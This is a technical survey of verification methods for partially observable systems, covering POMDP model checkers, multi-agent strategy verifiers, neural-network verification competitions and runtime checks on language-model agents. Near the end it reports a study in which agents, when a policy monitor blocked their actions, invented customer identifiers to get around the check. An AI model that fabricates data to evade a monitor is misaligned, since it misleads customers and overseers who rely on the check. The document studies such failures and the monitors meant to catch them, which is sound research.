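The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a partly visible model is to check. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) analyses a children's board game with 22,469 states. When the players can see everything, the model checker Storm computes their best chance of winning in 0.015 seconds. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar et al., 2026) tests Storm on a 25-cell grid where a robot cannot tell one safe cell from another. Storm explores 17.8 million beliefs in nearly four minutes and returns a policy with no guaranteed chance of keeping the robot safe.

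### A lower bound from a policy the robot can follow

The states of the belief MDP are the agent's beliefs, and there can be infinitely many of them. PRISM and Storm therefore build a finite part of the MDP and estimate the value of the beliefs they leave out.

Any policy the robot could carry out gives a lower bound on the best probability of success. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Storm unfolds the belief MDP from the starting belief and stops after a fixed number of beliefs. It assigns each belief where it stopped the value that some simpler policy achieves from there.

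In the four-cell corridor, for example, the robot is equally likely to start in cell 2 or cell 3 and has to unload in cell 3. Suppose the simple policy at the edge is "unload now". With no exploration, the lower bound is 0.5. If the tool explores one move to the right, the robot sees the right end with probability 0.4 and can then always succeed by driving back to cell 3. With probability 0.6 it still sees the aisle, and unloading then succeeds with probability 5/6. The bound rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9.

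| Moves to the right before the robot gives up and unloads | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.996 |

If the specification requires 0.95, the tool can stop after two moves, even though the robot's belief would go on changing forever.

### An upper bound from extra information

To show that a specification is out of reach, the tool needs an upper bound on the probability of success, because a lower bound leaves open that a better policy might exist. It gets the upper bound by assuming that the robot has information it doesn't really have. Extra information can't reduce the best probability of success, since the robot can ignore it.

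Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, describe how Storm does this. At the edge of the explored part, it can assume that the robot suddenly sees the exact state:

V(b) ≤ Σ_s b(s) · V_full(s)

Here V(b) is the best probability of success from belief *b*, and V_full(s) is the best probability from state *s* if everything is visible. In the corridor the bound is 1, which is exact, but it is often far too optimistic. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for one more action. The robot can unload to the left, which works only in cell 2, or to the right, which works only in cell 3. If both cells are equally likely, the best probability of success is 1/2. If the robot's cell were visible, it could always succeed, so the bound is 1.

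A grid of selected beliefs gives a tighter bound. If *b* is a weighted average of grid beliefs gᵢ with weights wᵢ, then

V(b) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · V(gᵢ)

On a grid where the probability of cell 3 can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, the robot's belief of 1/2 lies halfway between 1/3 and 2/3. If a hint shifted the belief to one of these two values, each with probability 1/2, the robot could unload on the likelier side and succeed with probability 2/3 in both cases. It can do no better without the hint, so 2/3 is an upper bound on its actual chance of success.

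On a coarser grid with only 0, 1/2 and 1, the belief is a grid point, and the bound is exactly 1/2. A finer grid can therefore give a worse bound. Andriushchenko and colleagues found something similar in PRISM, which did unusually well on one benchmark at a resolution of only 3.

In a longer task, the tool replaces every new belief with the grid beliefs around it and uses the weights as probabilities. This produces a finite, fully observable MDP that a standard algorithm can solve. PRISM then evaluates the resulting policy on the original problem to get a lower bound. Storm computes its two bounds independently, creates only the grid beliefs it reaches, and can use a different resolution for each observation.

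The number of grid beliefs grows quickly as the grid gets finer. The warehouse robot has 1,000 states and 50 observations, each shared by 20 states. If every probability in a belief must be a multiple of 1/4, there are about 443,000 grid beliefs. With multiples of 1/12, there are about seven billion.

Bork and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a nine-state POMDP. The best memoryless policy reaches the target with probability 0.58, and a policy with some memory raises this to 0.64. Full information would give an upper bound of 1, which a small grid lowers to 0.75. They report that the true value lies between 0.65 and 0.70. The bounds of 0.64 and 0.75 would settle a specification that required a probability of at least 0.6 or 0.8, but not one that required at least 0.7.

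### Loops that keep the upper bound high

Exploring more beliefs doesn't always lower the upper bound. Suppose the robot with one action left can also wait without using up that action, which leaves its belief unchanged. The tool starts with an upper bound of 1 and updates it to the value of the best action. Unloading gives 1/2, but waiting leads back to the same belief, whose current bound is 1, so the bound stays at 1 however often the tool repeats the update.

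*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) introduced HSVI-RP, an algorithm that handles such loops. It periodically resets the upper bounds inside the explored part to the lower bounds, keeps the upper bounds at the edge, and recalculates. In the example, the bound restarts at 1/2 and stays at that correct value because both actions give 1/2. HSVI-RP also searches in depth along promising sequences of actions, while Storm explores beliefs level by level.

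Discounting removes the problem of loops but makes the results much less accurate. The same paper tested SARSOP, a widely used planner that discounts later steps, on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. With a discount factor of 0.95, SARSOP gave a value of at most 0.049, while the actual probability of reaching the goal is about 0.78.

### What current tools manage on small models

The newest comparison, from May 2026, is by Chakraborty and colleagues. They used a machine with 20 processor cores and 251 gigabytes of memory and set a time limit of ten minutes. None of the models had much more than 400 states.

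On the grids, a tenth of the cells are holes, which the robot must avoid forever, and each move fails with probability 0.1. Because moves fail at random, new beliefs keep appearing, so Storm always leaves some beliefs unexplored. Its simple policies can't guarantee that the robot stays safe from those beliefs onward, so its result was 0 on every grid size. PAYNT, a tool that searches directly for controllers with little memory, needed 0.004 seconds on the 25-cell grids to find a policy that is safe with probability above 0.5. In these grids, choosing the same action in every safe cell is enough.

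Randomness in an agent's moves can matter more than the size of the model. In a 15-state model of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, Storm explored 22 beliefs when every move succeeded. When one move in five failed, it explored 17 million and took 232 seconds.

A card game in the same comparison shows how the number of possible beliefs grows when the agent has to count. One card in a small deck is secretly duplicated, and the player must guess which card was duplicated by drawing cards at random. With N cards, the player has 2N steps.

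| Cards | States | Beliefs explored by Storm | Best probability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 40 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 94 | 320 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 197 | 2,526 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 356 | 19,603 | 0.51 |

Going from two cards to five multiplies the number of states by ten and the number of beliefs by almost 500. In a variant where a card is missing instead, the five-card game has 306 states but only 919 beliefs. In this variant, the player needs to remember which cards have appeared, but not how often.

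PAYNT fails when a policy needs a lot of memory. In one model with 154 states, a robot must drive right 50 times and then down, without being able to see where it is. Storm solved this in about a second, but PAYNT ran out of time because the number of possible controllers grows exponentially with their memory. Chakraborty and colleagues' tool, CPLUS, found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds. It uses a sampling-based planner to choose actions after various histories and builds a controller from those choices. Storm then checks the controller, and if the check fails, CPLUS uses the counterexample to correct it. CPLUS may find no solution if the planner is bad, but any controller it returns has passed the check. It struggles with models that have many different observations. On the five-card game above, PAYNT and CPLUS both failed, and only Storm returned a result.

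The HSVI-RP comparison gives lower and upper bounds, so the gap between them shows how much remains unknown. The experiments ran on one processor core with 32 gigabytes of memory and a two-hour time limit. In the refuelling models, a rover crosses a grid and has to recharge on the way.

| Model | HSVI-RP's bounds | Time | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle grid, side 4 | 0.928–0.928 | under 1 second | 194 |
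| Obstacle grid, side 20 | 0.782–0.783 | 33 seconds | 12,000 |
| Refuelling, side 6 | 0.672–0.672 | 1.4 seconds | 387 |
| Refuelling, side 8 | 0.445–0.446 | 20 seconds | 3,700 |
| Refuelling, side 20 | 0.328–0.999 | 23 minutes | 32,000 |
| Drone 4-1 | 0.884–0.957 | 2 hours | 51,000 |

On the smallest obstacle grid, Storm found the same lower bound as HSVI-RP but explored ten million beliefs to do so, and PRISM's bounds were 0.21 and 1. On the largest refuelling grid, no tool found an upper bound below 0.999. With a lower bound of 0.328, an engineer who needed the rover to arrive with probability at least 0.5 could not tell whether it would meet that requirement.

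Increasing the resolution or the number of controller memory states soon exhausts the available memory or time. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, with limits of one hour and 32 gigabytes, PRISM failed on a small grid at every resolution above 11. Storm ran out of memory on a refuelling model of side 10 at resolutions above 5. PAYNT timed out on an obstacle grid of side 4 when they asked for controllers with more than five memory states.

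### The same models with and without full visibility

Bork and colleagues also computed the values the agent could achieve if it saw everything. The table combines these values and their model sizes with the best bounds for partial information from either their work or the HSVI-RP comparison.

| Model | States | Best probability, all visible | Best probability, partly visible | Time for partly visible model |
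|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle grid, side 4 | 17 | 1 | 0.928 | under 1 second |
| Refuelling, side 6 | 208 | 0.98 | 0.672 | 1.4 seconds |
| Refuelling, side 8 | 470 | 0.99 | 0.445–0.446 | 20 seconds |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.890–0.942 | gap still open after 2 hours |
| Six dining cryptographers | 70,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 8.5 seconds |

A designer who ignored the rover's poor sensors would expect it to cross the larger refuelling grid 99 times in 100, but it can do so fewer than 45 times. Assuming full observability therefore gives a poor substitute for the partially observable result, even though it takes much less computation.

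The last model, of the dining cryptographers protocol, has by far the most states, yet it was one of the easier ones. In this protocol, a group finds out whether one of its members paid for dinner without revealing who. The POMDP has only finitely many reachable beliefs, and Storm explored them all. The result, 0.2, equals the chance of picking the payer at random from the other five diners. Storm also computed a one-sided bound for a network model with about 200,000 states in under ten seconds, although exploring all of that model's beliefs exceeded the one-hour limit.

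The board game of Volk and colleagues is easy for a similar reason. Players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. If they can't see the trees but can count what they have picked, they always know the state, so their best chance of winning is 0.631, the same as when they can see the trees. Volk and colleagues then let another player secretly steal some fruit before the game starts. The best chance of winning is now 0.666 with full information and 0.660 without. Storm's upper and lower bounds still meet, but the check takes much longer than for the visible game.

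An inaccurate model can matter more than hidden information. When Volk and colleagues let each face of the die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, the best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80.

### Searching for strategies that a team can carry out

Tools for several agents usually check whether a coalition has uniform strategies that guarantee its goal, whatever the other agents do. As He and colleagues note, the model checker MCMAS and its extension MCMAS-SLK search only for memoryless strategies, which keeps the problem decidable. *I Would If I Could* (2026) summarises the standard algorithm, which guesses a uniform memoryless strategy and then checks it.

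A real computer has to work through the candidate strategies because it can't guess the right one, and there can be 10^12 of them even for two simple robots. *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) presents STV (StraTegic Verifier), a tool designed to avoid most of this work.

One of its methods builds strategies forwards from the initial state and chooses an action only when an agent makes a new observation. If each of two robots has four actions and can make only three different observations before the task ends, there are 4^6 = 4,096 pairs of strategies to consider. The search also discards dominated choices. If one partial strategy can leave a robot in cell 5 or cell 6, and another with the same starting point always leaves it in cell 5, the tool can drop the first, because any continuation that wins from both cells also wins from cell 5 alone.

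STV can also look for strategies with perfect recall, but the user has to limit the length of the history it examines.

### Two easier questions instead of one hard one

STV's other main method, which Jamroga, Knapik, Kurpiewski and Mikulski published in 2019, avoids searching through all uniform strategies by replacing the original question with two easier ones. The answers to these are an upper and a lower bound on the original answer.

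For the upper bound, the tool assumes the coalition sees the full state, which lets the tool work backwards from the goal one state at a time. If the coalition fails even then, it also fails with partial information.

To compute the lower bound, the tool checks a stricter condition than the original question. It again works backwards from the goal, but handles whole groups of states at once. Two states belong to the same group if some member of the coalition can't tell them apart, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Kurpiewski calls such a group a common knowledge neighbourhood. The coalition has to commit to one strategy for the whole group, and if it still succeeds, it has a uniform strategy.

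As an example, a robot is in one of two aisles that look identical and wants to reach a charger.

| Position of the chargers | Upper bound: robot knows its aisle | Lower bound: one action for both aisles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end of both aisles | Succeeds | Succeeds | The robot can reach a charger |
| No charger in either aisle | Fails | Fails | The robot cannot reach a charger |
| Left end of one, right end of the other | Succeeds | Fails | Not settled |

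In the first two cases the bounds agree and the tool stops. In the third it has to run a search. Both bounds are sound, so the method never gives a wrong answer about the model, but it may give no answer. The lower bound can also miss strategies that exist, and Kurpiewski includes small models where this happens.

The method saves the most work when the groups are small. If robot A cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2, and robot B cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3, all three states belong to one group. With several poorly informed agents, such chains can link a large part of the model into one group, and the tool must again search for a strategy that covers nearly all the states at once.

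### Shrinking the model before the search

The two bounds reduce the number of strategies to consider, but not the number of states. STV keeps every state in memory, with lists of its outgoing and incoming transitions. The incoming lists make working backwards faster but use more memory. Kurpiewski names this trade-off as the main difficulty in building the tool.

Partial-order reduction can shrink the model before verification. In Kurpiewski's example, trains share a tunnel, and a controller admits one at a time. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel or away, and the controller's signal is red or green. With two trains there are 18 combinations, of which eight are reachable. With 20 trains, about 11.5 million states are reachable. Trains that are away can return in any order, and if the specification mentions only the tunnel, the tool may explore just one of these orders.

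For strategic properties, the reduced model must preserve what the agents can achieve as well as which executions are possible. STV applies the reduction only to asynchronous models, in which agents act at their own pace and synchronise on shared actions. The user must also list the facts that the reduction should preserve. In a 2022 case study on electronic voting, Jamroga, Sidoruk, Kurpiewski and others combined model reduction with a parallel checker.

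A newer method by Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim (2025) builds a smaller model around a single agent and approximates everything else. They proved that the results carry over to the full system. This addresses state-space explosion more directly, because the checker can work on the agent's own model, but the approximation can again leave a question undecided.

### Experiments on voting, bridge and drones

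Kurpiewski tested these methods on several families of models. The voting models contain voters and a coercer, who tries to force a voter to vote a certain way. Some of them describe a simplified election, with or without the chance to vote again. Others describe Selene, a protocol in which voters can check that the system has recorded their votes. A typical question is whether the coercer has a strategy for finding out if the voter obeyed.

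In the bridge models, a player has to win the last few tricks without knowing how the remaining cards are divided between the opponents. In the drone models, drones with limited energy have to visit places on a map of part of Kraków that includes air pollution measurements. Some experiments involve one drone, and another involves two drones with five units of energy. Kurpiewski also modelled factories in which robots carry goods between machines, a case similar to the warehouse. His example factory has two machines, two robots and three obstacles. His questions included whether the robots can keep production going and whether any robot gets left behind.

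He reports that the approximation and search methods were often several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools. In many cases, STV gave conclusive answers for models with millions of states, which exact methods could not handle. These models are still far smaller than the 10^15 states of five warehouse robots, and the approximation can't help if the global model doesn't fit into memory.

These results come from the tool's developer, who also designed most of the models. They show that some voting, card and factory models have enough structure for the bounds to meet. They don't show how often the bounds would meet for an arbitrary team of robots, which depends on the information the agents share. Kurpiewski partly addressed this by generating random models, some with large groups of indistinguishable states and others with small ones, and comparing the methods on both.

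### Why the figures resist comparison

In 1992, symbolic model checkers handled more than 10^20 states for fully visible systems. The largest POMDP above with an exact value has about 70,000 states, and STV's largest multi-agent models have millions. These differences can't be attributed to partial information alone.

The symbolic checkers, the POMDP tools and STV performed different tasks. The symbolic checkers examined systems with fixed behaviour. The POMDP tools searched for the best policy and computed its value, and STV searched for strategies that always work. Checking a fixed controller for a POMDP is far easier than finding a good one. The 1992 models also had a regular structure that decision diagrams compress well, while STV stores each state individually.

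Software quality also accounts for part of the gap, so a limit that one tool hits may have little to do with the difficulty of the problem. Storm was several orders of magnitude faster than PRISM in the 2020 tests. Bork and colleagues attribute this mainly to Storm building the belief MDP as needed and to better engineering. At grid resolution 12, PRISM ran out of memory on an obstacle-grid model with 17 states, while Storm finished in 164 seconds.

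Standard benchmarks would help, but there are few. The quantitative verification competition reported by Andriushchenko and colleagues used 229 benchmark instances to compare how tools explore state spaces, 66 for problems with several objectives, and only three for POMDPs, one for each tool. The organisers considered a direct comparison of the POMDP tools misleading because PRISM gives both upper and lower bounds, Storm can compute either bound separately, and PAYNT gives only the bound that its controllers achieve.

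The tools' developers have also built or selected most of the test models. Bork and colleagues took theirs from an earlier PRISM paper and added variants of common grid puzzles. The models in the HSVI-RP comparison came from later work on Storm, and Chakraborty and colleagues again used mazes, refuelling rovers and grids. Reusing models lets researchers measure progress from one paper to the next. But it could also leave engineers, after a decade of tool development, with excellent results for rovers on small grids and little evidence of how the tools would perform on a system such as a warehouse.

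## Experiments on neural networks and language-model agents

The robots in the earlier examples follow rules that someone wrote, such as "if the next cell is free, advance". The behaviour of a robot that recognises pallets with a neural network depends instead on thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm adjusted until the network gave mostly correct answers on a set of examples. A verifier can read every parameter, but the parameters contain no locks, tokens or independent actions that it could use to shrink the problem.

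The input space is also enormous. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7398 such images. Often nobody can write a formal specification. An engineer can state formally that two robots must never share a cell, but cannot formally define which of those images show a pallet.

### Verifying one pass through a network

Researchers therefore verify properties that they can define. The most common is local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a small amount ε. More generally, a query consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs. The verification tool has to prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X, or find an x in X for which it is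 not.

In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A unit is therefore linear as long as its sum doesn't change sign. A verifier could split the query into cases, one for each combination of positive and negative sums, and solve each case by linear programming. But *n* units can produce as many as 2^*n* cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have only 300 units each, so there can be about 10^90 cases for each network.

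The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is in NP because anyone who claims that a counterexample exists can name the case that contains it, and linear programming then confirms the claim in polynomial time. It is among the hardest problems in NP because a small network can encode a SAT formula. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test queries built this way. Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the clause "a or b or not c" can become the unit

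ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all of these values 0 satisfies the formula, so a tool that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would also solve SAT quickly.

NP is a lower complexity class than PSPACE, the class for model checking succinct models. The network computes its answer in a single pass, so the verifier has no sequence of states to explore unless the network controls a system.

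### Bounds first, cases later

Most leading tools try to avoid the cases by bounding the output. Suppose a robot measures how far it has drifted from the centre of an aisle, as a number x between −1 and 1, and reduces its speed by

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The specification requires y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method gives each unit its own interval. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the method only shows that y ≤ 2, which isn't enough to prove the specification holds. The bound is too high because the two units can't both be 1 for the same x.

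Linear bounds keep track of x. If z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, a straight line above the bend. Adding the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

and the property holds for every x without any case split.

In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, and the bound may again be too loose. The tool then uses branch and bound. It picks one unit, treats positive and negative sums as separate cases, and calculates new bounds for each. If the bounds prove the property for a case, the tool drops that case. Otherwise it splits the case further. In the example, even the interval method succeeds after one split, because for x ≥ 0 the second unit is always 0 and the first is at most 1.

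A verifier needs to split only the units whose sum can change sign within the region. For a tiny change to an image, these may be a small share of the units, which is why tools can verify some very large networks. The ReluSplitter benchmark tests the effect of these units by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more such units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

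### The networks in the 2026 competition

The seventh annual competition, in July 2026, ranked 13 tools on 3,618 queries. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN came first. It adjusts the slopes of its lines to get the tightest bound and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second. A deliberately simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds, without case splits, came ninth.

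The table shows the range of networks. The last column counts the inputs that can vary in a query.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image classification by small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
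| cGAN | Generating camera images and estimating distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 | Image classification | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The largest network, VGG-16, has ten thousand times as many parameters as ACAS Xu, but it is tested with only 18 queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The easiest queries change only one pixel. Proving a property for changes to one pixel of one photograph gives very little information about how the network handles other photographs.

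The transformers are more relevant to language models, which use the same basic architecture. Transformers multiply intermediate values by one another and apply several curved functions, so straight lines approximate them less closely than they approximate ReLU units. The benchmark therefore uses small networks of two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaces one standard operation with one that is easier to verify. These networks classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. For comparison, Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of these transformers.

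Verifiers can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. In tests that Ladner and colleagues report, the verifier α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for all small changes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
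| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is slightly more accurate, but the tool could prove less about it. Some of the unproved images may well be safe, since a timeout does not show that an image is unsafe.

Even a successful proof may not hold for the deployed network, a problem that circuits don't have. Many of the algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds every result, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it. The organisers now settle such cases by running each counterexample through one fixed version of the software. Their verdict holds only for that version, since another may round differently.

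The competition also includes a language task. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies it, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated many rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The tool must prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the small network but not the language model in front of it, so a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

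### Cameras inside a control loop

A POMDP lists which observations each state can produce. Nobody can write that list for a robot's camera, because the image depends on light, shadows and dirt on the floor as well as the robot's position. One approach is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce the images.

A benchmark called LinearizeNN does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The generator takes these two numbers, plus two more between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces an image. The controller takes the image and chooses a steering command. Joining the two networks gives one network with only four inputs, which is far easier to verify than one with thousands of pixels. The tool then has to prove that, within a small region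 of states, the command always stays close to a simple linear formula:

A·x + b + lower margin ≤ command ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

If the proof succeeds, an engineer analysing the whole journey can replace the network in that region with the formula and treat the margins as bounded noise. The controller is fixed and uses only the current image, so the engineer doesn't have to search for a strategy or track belief supports, and the undecidable problems of partial information don't arise.

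The proof covers every image the generator can produce from those four numbers, but a real camera may deliver others, for example in fog or with a lorry on the taxiway. No proof about the joined network can rule this out, so someone has to compare generated images with real ones.

Other benchmarks, such as cersyve, address behaviour over time directly. In cersyve, a network marks some states as safe, and the query combines that network with the controller and the laws of motion. The tool has to prove that every marked state meets the safety constraint and that one step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. The marked states then form an inductive invariant, like the ones IC3 searches for, so a proof about a single step guarantees safety for unlimited time from any marked state. The control tasks have two to six state variables, which the networks receive directly rather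 than through a camera. The networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

### Checking the plans of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action, such as searching a database, sending a message or moving a robot. The model is far too large for the methods above, so researchers instead verify its plans, the program around it, or each action as it happens.

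*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of this kind. The survey is a useful overview, but its evidence is thin. It rates its certainty as "very low" for seven of its nine main claims, usually because each depends on one or two studies in a narrow setting. One person selected the studies, and 15 of them are preprints. When two co-authors later helped screen a new search by title and abstract, all three agreed that 11 relevant papers were missing and that three of the included ones didn't meet the survey's own criteria.

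Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, show how model checking of a plan works:

1. A language model reads a plan in ordinary English and turns each fact, such as "the package is on the shelf", into a yes-or-no variable.
2. It writes each action as a rule with preconditions and effects, and adds a counter that makes the actions happen in the planned order.
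3. It writes the goal as an LTL formula of the form F goal.
4. The model checker NuSMV checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

With GPT-5, about 7 per cent of the translations gave no usable result. Among the rest, the method correctly judged whether the plan was valid in 95.9 per cent of cases. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 directly whether the plan was valid, its answer was correct in 99.6 per cent of cases. The model checker is reliable, so the extra errors must come from the translation. In some cases the translated model passed the check but didn't match the plan.

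Other studies in the survey found larger translation errors. On a benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o wrote formally valid descriptions 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. A fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. Somebody still has to detect the remaining errors, because a model checker has only the translation and can't find them.

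### Does a longer plan have exponentially more states?

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that current methods can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions but not longer ones, because the number of states grows exponentially with plan length. This range reflects the tasks researchers have tried more than a measured limit. Ramani and colleagues, whom the survey cites at one point for the range, report no such limit.

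The claim about exponential growth is wrong for a fixed plan. If the starting state is known and each action has one outcome, a plan of 30 actions passes through at most 31 states and a plan of 500 actions at most 501, so a model checker could check either plan very quickly.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of 30 steps has 10^30 possible plans, but many of them lead to the same state. If the specification and the effects of the tools depend on only ten yes-or-no facts, there are at most 1,024 states, however long the agent runs. The survey's claim is correct if the verifier has to predict what the model will do next, because the model's choice can depend on everything it has read so far, so each history counts as a separate state. The obstacle is therefore the agent's memory and the number of choices at each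 step, rather than the length of the plan itself.

This also explains why AgentProof, another tool in the survey, is fast. Some developers fix the order of an agent's steps in advance as a graph, whose nodes are calls to models, tools or people. AgentProof extracts the graph from the code, turns each policy into a small automaton and runs the two in step. A graph of 5,000 nodes and an automaton with three states give at most 15,000 combinations, so the check can take less than a second. In a test of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a policy that required human approval. The method doesn't cover agents that work out their steps as they go, which, according to the survey, is how most deployed agents work.

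### A model that may answer anything

AgentVerify, described in a 2026 preprint, covers agents whose next step depends on a language model's output, without trying to predict that output. It represents the program around the model as a finite-state machine and the model as an oracle that may return any answer. Wherever the program calls the model, the checker explores every answer the program could accept.

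Suppose a dispatcher agent in the warehouse can ask to open a fire door, and the program opens it only after a person approves. The specification is

G (door_opens → approved)

The checker explores the model's possible outputs, including polite requests, a hundred repeated requests, claims that someone has already approved, and nonsense. If no sequence of outputs opens the door without approval, the property holds for any language model, including a future version or one that an attacker has manipulated, because the program enforces it whatever the model outputs.

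For the same reason, the method can't show that the agent will do anything useful. The oracle may give any answer, including "wait" forever, so F delivered fails unless the designer adds assumptions about the model. The method also can't show that the person approves the right requests, since the model writes the text that the person reads. The finite-state machine has to include every route from the model to the door. If the agent can run code on a computer that controls the doors, a property proved for the machine may not hold in the warehouse. The survey lists AgentVerify among the studies at high risk of bias, so there is little independent evidence of how well it works on real agents.

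### Several agents and the missing strategic logic

Two studies in the survey deal with several agents: AgentVerify and a study that verifies how language models divide tasks among robots in a factory. Neither uses ATL or another strategic logic. The factory study combines all the robots into one automaton and checks LTL formulas for collisions and task order. This can establish whether a given allocation is safe, but not whether the robots could coordinate with the information each has.

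The survey explains this gap partly by the undecidability of ATL for agents with partial information and perfect recall. Its complexity table omits the recall condition and lists ATL with partial information as undecidable. The problem is decidable for memoryless strategies, as the theorems on several agents showed, and also for any fixed limit on memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent without other storage has finite memory. But decidability helps little in practice. If the limit is 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each can take 100,000 values, there are about 10^500,000 possible texts, and a strategy has to prescribe an action for each.

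Strategic logic can show that a good strategy exists, but not that a language model will follow it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in an auction designed so that no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in 3.3 per cent, although its bids were usually close to that value. For negotiations, Albayaydh and Zhao check each message against the rules of the protocol before the other agent receives it. They describe this as much lighter than model checking, because it examines only the messages that agents send.

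### Blocking unsafe actions

Several systems in the survey check actions similarly. AgentSpec applies rules written by developers before each action, such as a rule that could stop a robot from entering an aisle while a person is in it. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household agents, and evaluating a rule took milliseconds. Such a check needs no state space, but it covers only the next action.

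Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "verify the customer's identity before changing an order". It translates the rules into logic, and a solver checks each tool call against them while the language model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, the system steers the model to a permitted alternative. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task completion rate rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Compliance was measured only against the rules that someone had written.

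ProbGuard estimates the risk further ahead. It learns a Markov chain from records of earlier runs and warns when the probability of reaching an unsafe state is too high. In driving simulations it warned up to about 16 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. For household agents it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and they still completed 80 per cent of their tasks. The warnings depend on past runs, so they may be wrong if the agent or its surroundings change.

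A 2026 study by Tanmay Sah and co-authors, who coined the term "verifier tax", tested agents that handled customer requests under written policies. A monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the policies, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and without a violation. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get around the check, and when it blocked those too, they invented more.

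As in the toy corridor, enforcing a safety property can make it harder to achieve a liveness property, which here is finishing the task. Agent-C may have avoided the loss because it offered the model another action, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Sah and co-authors tested two fairly small models on a single benchmark, and nobody has replicated their figures. Some of the failures may have occurred because the models were bad at the tasks.

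### When agents act on old information

Agents that share a memory can also fail without breaking any rule. For example, a dispatcher agent correctly reads that aisle 4 is open and spends ten seconds writing a route through it. If another agent closes the aisle during those ten seconds, the dispatcher sends a robot into a closed aisle.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls this stale generation. He also describes three related problems: an agent chooses a tool that is no longer available, an agent builds on a result that another agent later withdraws, and an agent's actions take effect in the wrong order. He modelled all four in the specification language TLA+, and a model checker found an example of each with two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. These small examples show that the problems can occur, but finding none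 at that size would not have ruled them out in larger systems.

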